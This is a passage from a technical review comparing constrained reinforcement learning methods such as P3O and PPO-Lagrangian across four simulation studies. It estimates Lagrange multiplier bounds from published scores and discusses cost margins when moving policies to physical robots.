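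Different multiplier settings are the most likely cause. Belouadah and colleagues started the multiplier at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035, while Milosevic and colleagues took their baseline settings from the paper that introduced Safety Gymnasium. Milosevic and colleagues also scored only the final policy, which for an oscillating method can come from any point in the cycle, while Belouadah and colleagues scored the last 2 million steps of training. This difference in scoring may explain some of the differences in cost, but it probably doesn't explain the PointGoal reward, which varied by only about 2 around its average of 9.4 in the earlier study.

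This changes the ranking. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian earned about half as much reward as C-TRPO in the earlier study but more than C-TRPO in the later one. The same problem makes it hard to tell whether a fixed coefficient beats an adaptive one, since P3O's 5.7 on PointGoal is a little below one PPO-Lagrangian score and far below the other. On HalfCheetah, by contrast, PPO-Lagrangian looks strong in the earlier study and weak in the later one.

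We also can't combine the two tables into one ranking. On Humanoid, Belouadah and colleagues' PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward at a cost of 25.5 than plain PPO earned with no cost limit in Milosevic and colleagues' study. A limit can't raise the best achievable reward, so either the plain PPO runs were far from the best policy or the two setups differ in some other way. Comparisons within one study avoid this problem, but in all four studies the researchers ran the baselines themselves and reported the best overall results for their own method. P3O was the new method in one study and a baseline in the other three.

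### Did the coefficient exceed the multiplier?

Whether the penalty is exact depends on how $\kappa$ compares with $\lambda^*$, but none of the four studies reports an estimate of $\lambda^*$. Only Zhang and colleagues varied P3O's coefficient. Milosevic and colleagues used one schedule for C3PO, Belouadah and colleagues kept P3O's coefficient at 20, and Hazra and colleagues varied $\alpha$ and the cost limit but not the penalty coefficient $\eta$. The other sweeps described in earlier sections concern a quadratic penalty and a separate hinge for every state, not P3O's loss.

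We can roughly estimate the multiplier from the published scores. The inequality $J_R(\pi)-\lambda^*(J_C(\pi)-d)\le J_R(\pi^*)$, which earlier gave an upper bound on $\lambda^*$ from a policy under the cost limit, also gives a lower bound from a policy over it. We don't know $J_R(\pi^*)$, so we substitute the best reward any method earned within the limit.

For RacecarCircle, that reward is CPO's 29.8. Plain PPO earned 40.8 at a cost of 200, so

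$$\lambda^*\;\ge\;\frac{40.8-29.8}{200-25}\approx0.06 .$$

C3PO earned 25.9 at a cost of 5, so

$$\lambda^*\;\le\;\frac{29.8-25.9}{25-5}\approx0.2 .$$

The same calculation for Ant, with P3O's 3,122 as the best reward, gives a multiplier between about 2.6 and 7.9, in episode reward per unit of episode cost. These estimates are uncertain because the true optimum may be higher than the best recorded score and the averages are noisy. For example, PPO-Lagrangian earned 88 more reward than P3O on Ant while exceeding the cost limit by 3.9, which would require a multiplier of at least 23. Still, the multipliers for the two tasks probably differ by a factor of ten or more.

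A coefficient of 20 would be far above the estimate for RacecarCircle in these units. But P3O rescales the advantages, so the threshold is $\lambda^*\sigma_C/\sigma_R$, and the studies don't report either standard deviation. If the reward advantages on RacecarCircle are small compared with the cost advantages, rescaling could raise the threshold considerably.

If $\kappa$ is too small, a policy can gain more reward by violating the limit than it loses to the penalty, so we should see a high cost together with a high reward. On CarButton, P3O exceeded the limit by 16 but got a reward of only 0.2, compared with 18.2 for plain PPO. It is therefore more likely that the optimizer got stuck, or that the robot couldn't find a way to avoid the obstacles, than that the penalty was too weak. Only PID control met the limit on this task, and it ended with a negative reward.

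P3O's result on HalfCheetah is more ambiguous. Its cost of 27.0 was slightly over the limit, and its reward was close to the highest of any method with a cost limit on this task. This could happen because the coefficient was only slightly above the threshold and the cost estimates were noisy, or because training stopped too early. Repeating the runs with $\kappa=40$ would help distinguish these explanations, because a larger coefficient should remove the violation if the coefficient is the problem.

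P3O earned low rewards on PointGoal and RacecarCircle while staying well under the limit, so a larger penalty coefficient $\kappa$ wouldn't help there. If the penalty was too strong early in training, a smaller $\kappa$, or one that starts low and rises, should recover some of the reward without exceeding the limit. Zhang and colleagues' original algorithm includes a rising schedule, but the later studies tested P3O with a fixed value or with its recommended settings.

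### From simulators to physical robots

These four studies tested policies only on simulated Ants, cars and humanoids, not on physical robots. Milosevic and colleagues describe their results as limited to small-scale simulations with a single constraint per task. Researchers have used constrained reinforcement learning to train legged robots, and benchmark scores can't replace such hardware tests.

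What we want from a penalty could change on hardware. In a benchmark, the best method uses the whole cost allowance, because leaving some unused usually lowers the reward. A policy trained this way has no margin if the real robot behaves differently. If the robot slips more often on a real floor than in the simulator and its cost rises by 20%, a policy with a simulated cost of 25 would incur 30 and break the limit, while one with a simulated cost of 17 would incur about 20 and still meet it. The margin P3O leaves on PointGoal would be useful in that case if the method didn't also lose most of the reward.

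Training with a lower limit is a more direct way to get such a margin. We could train with a limit of 20 when the real one is 25, and choose the difference from measurements on the robot. An exact penalty suits this approach because the designer can set the margin directly through $d$ instead of indirectly through $\kappa$. The AntCircle sweep suggests that P3O can follow a changed limit in simulation. On hardware, the designer would also have to measure the cost reliably. A simulator records every collision and every step over the speed limit, but a physical robot has to detect them with sensors, and the penalty omits any cost the sensors miss.
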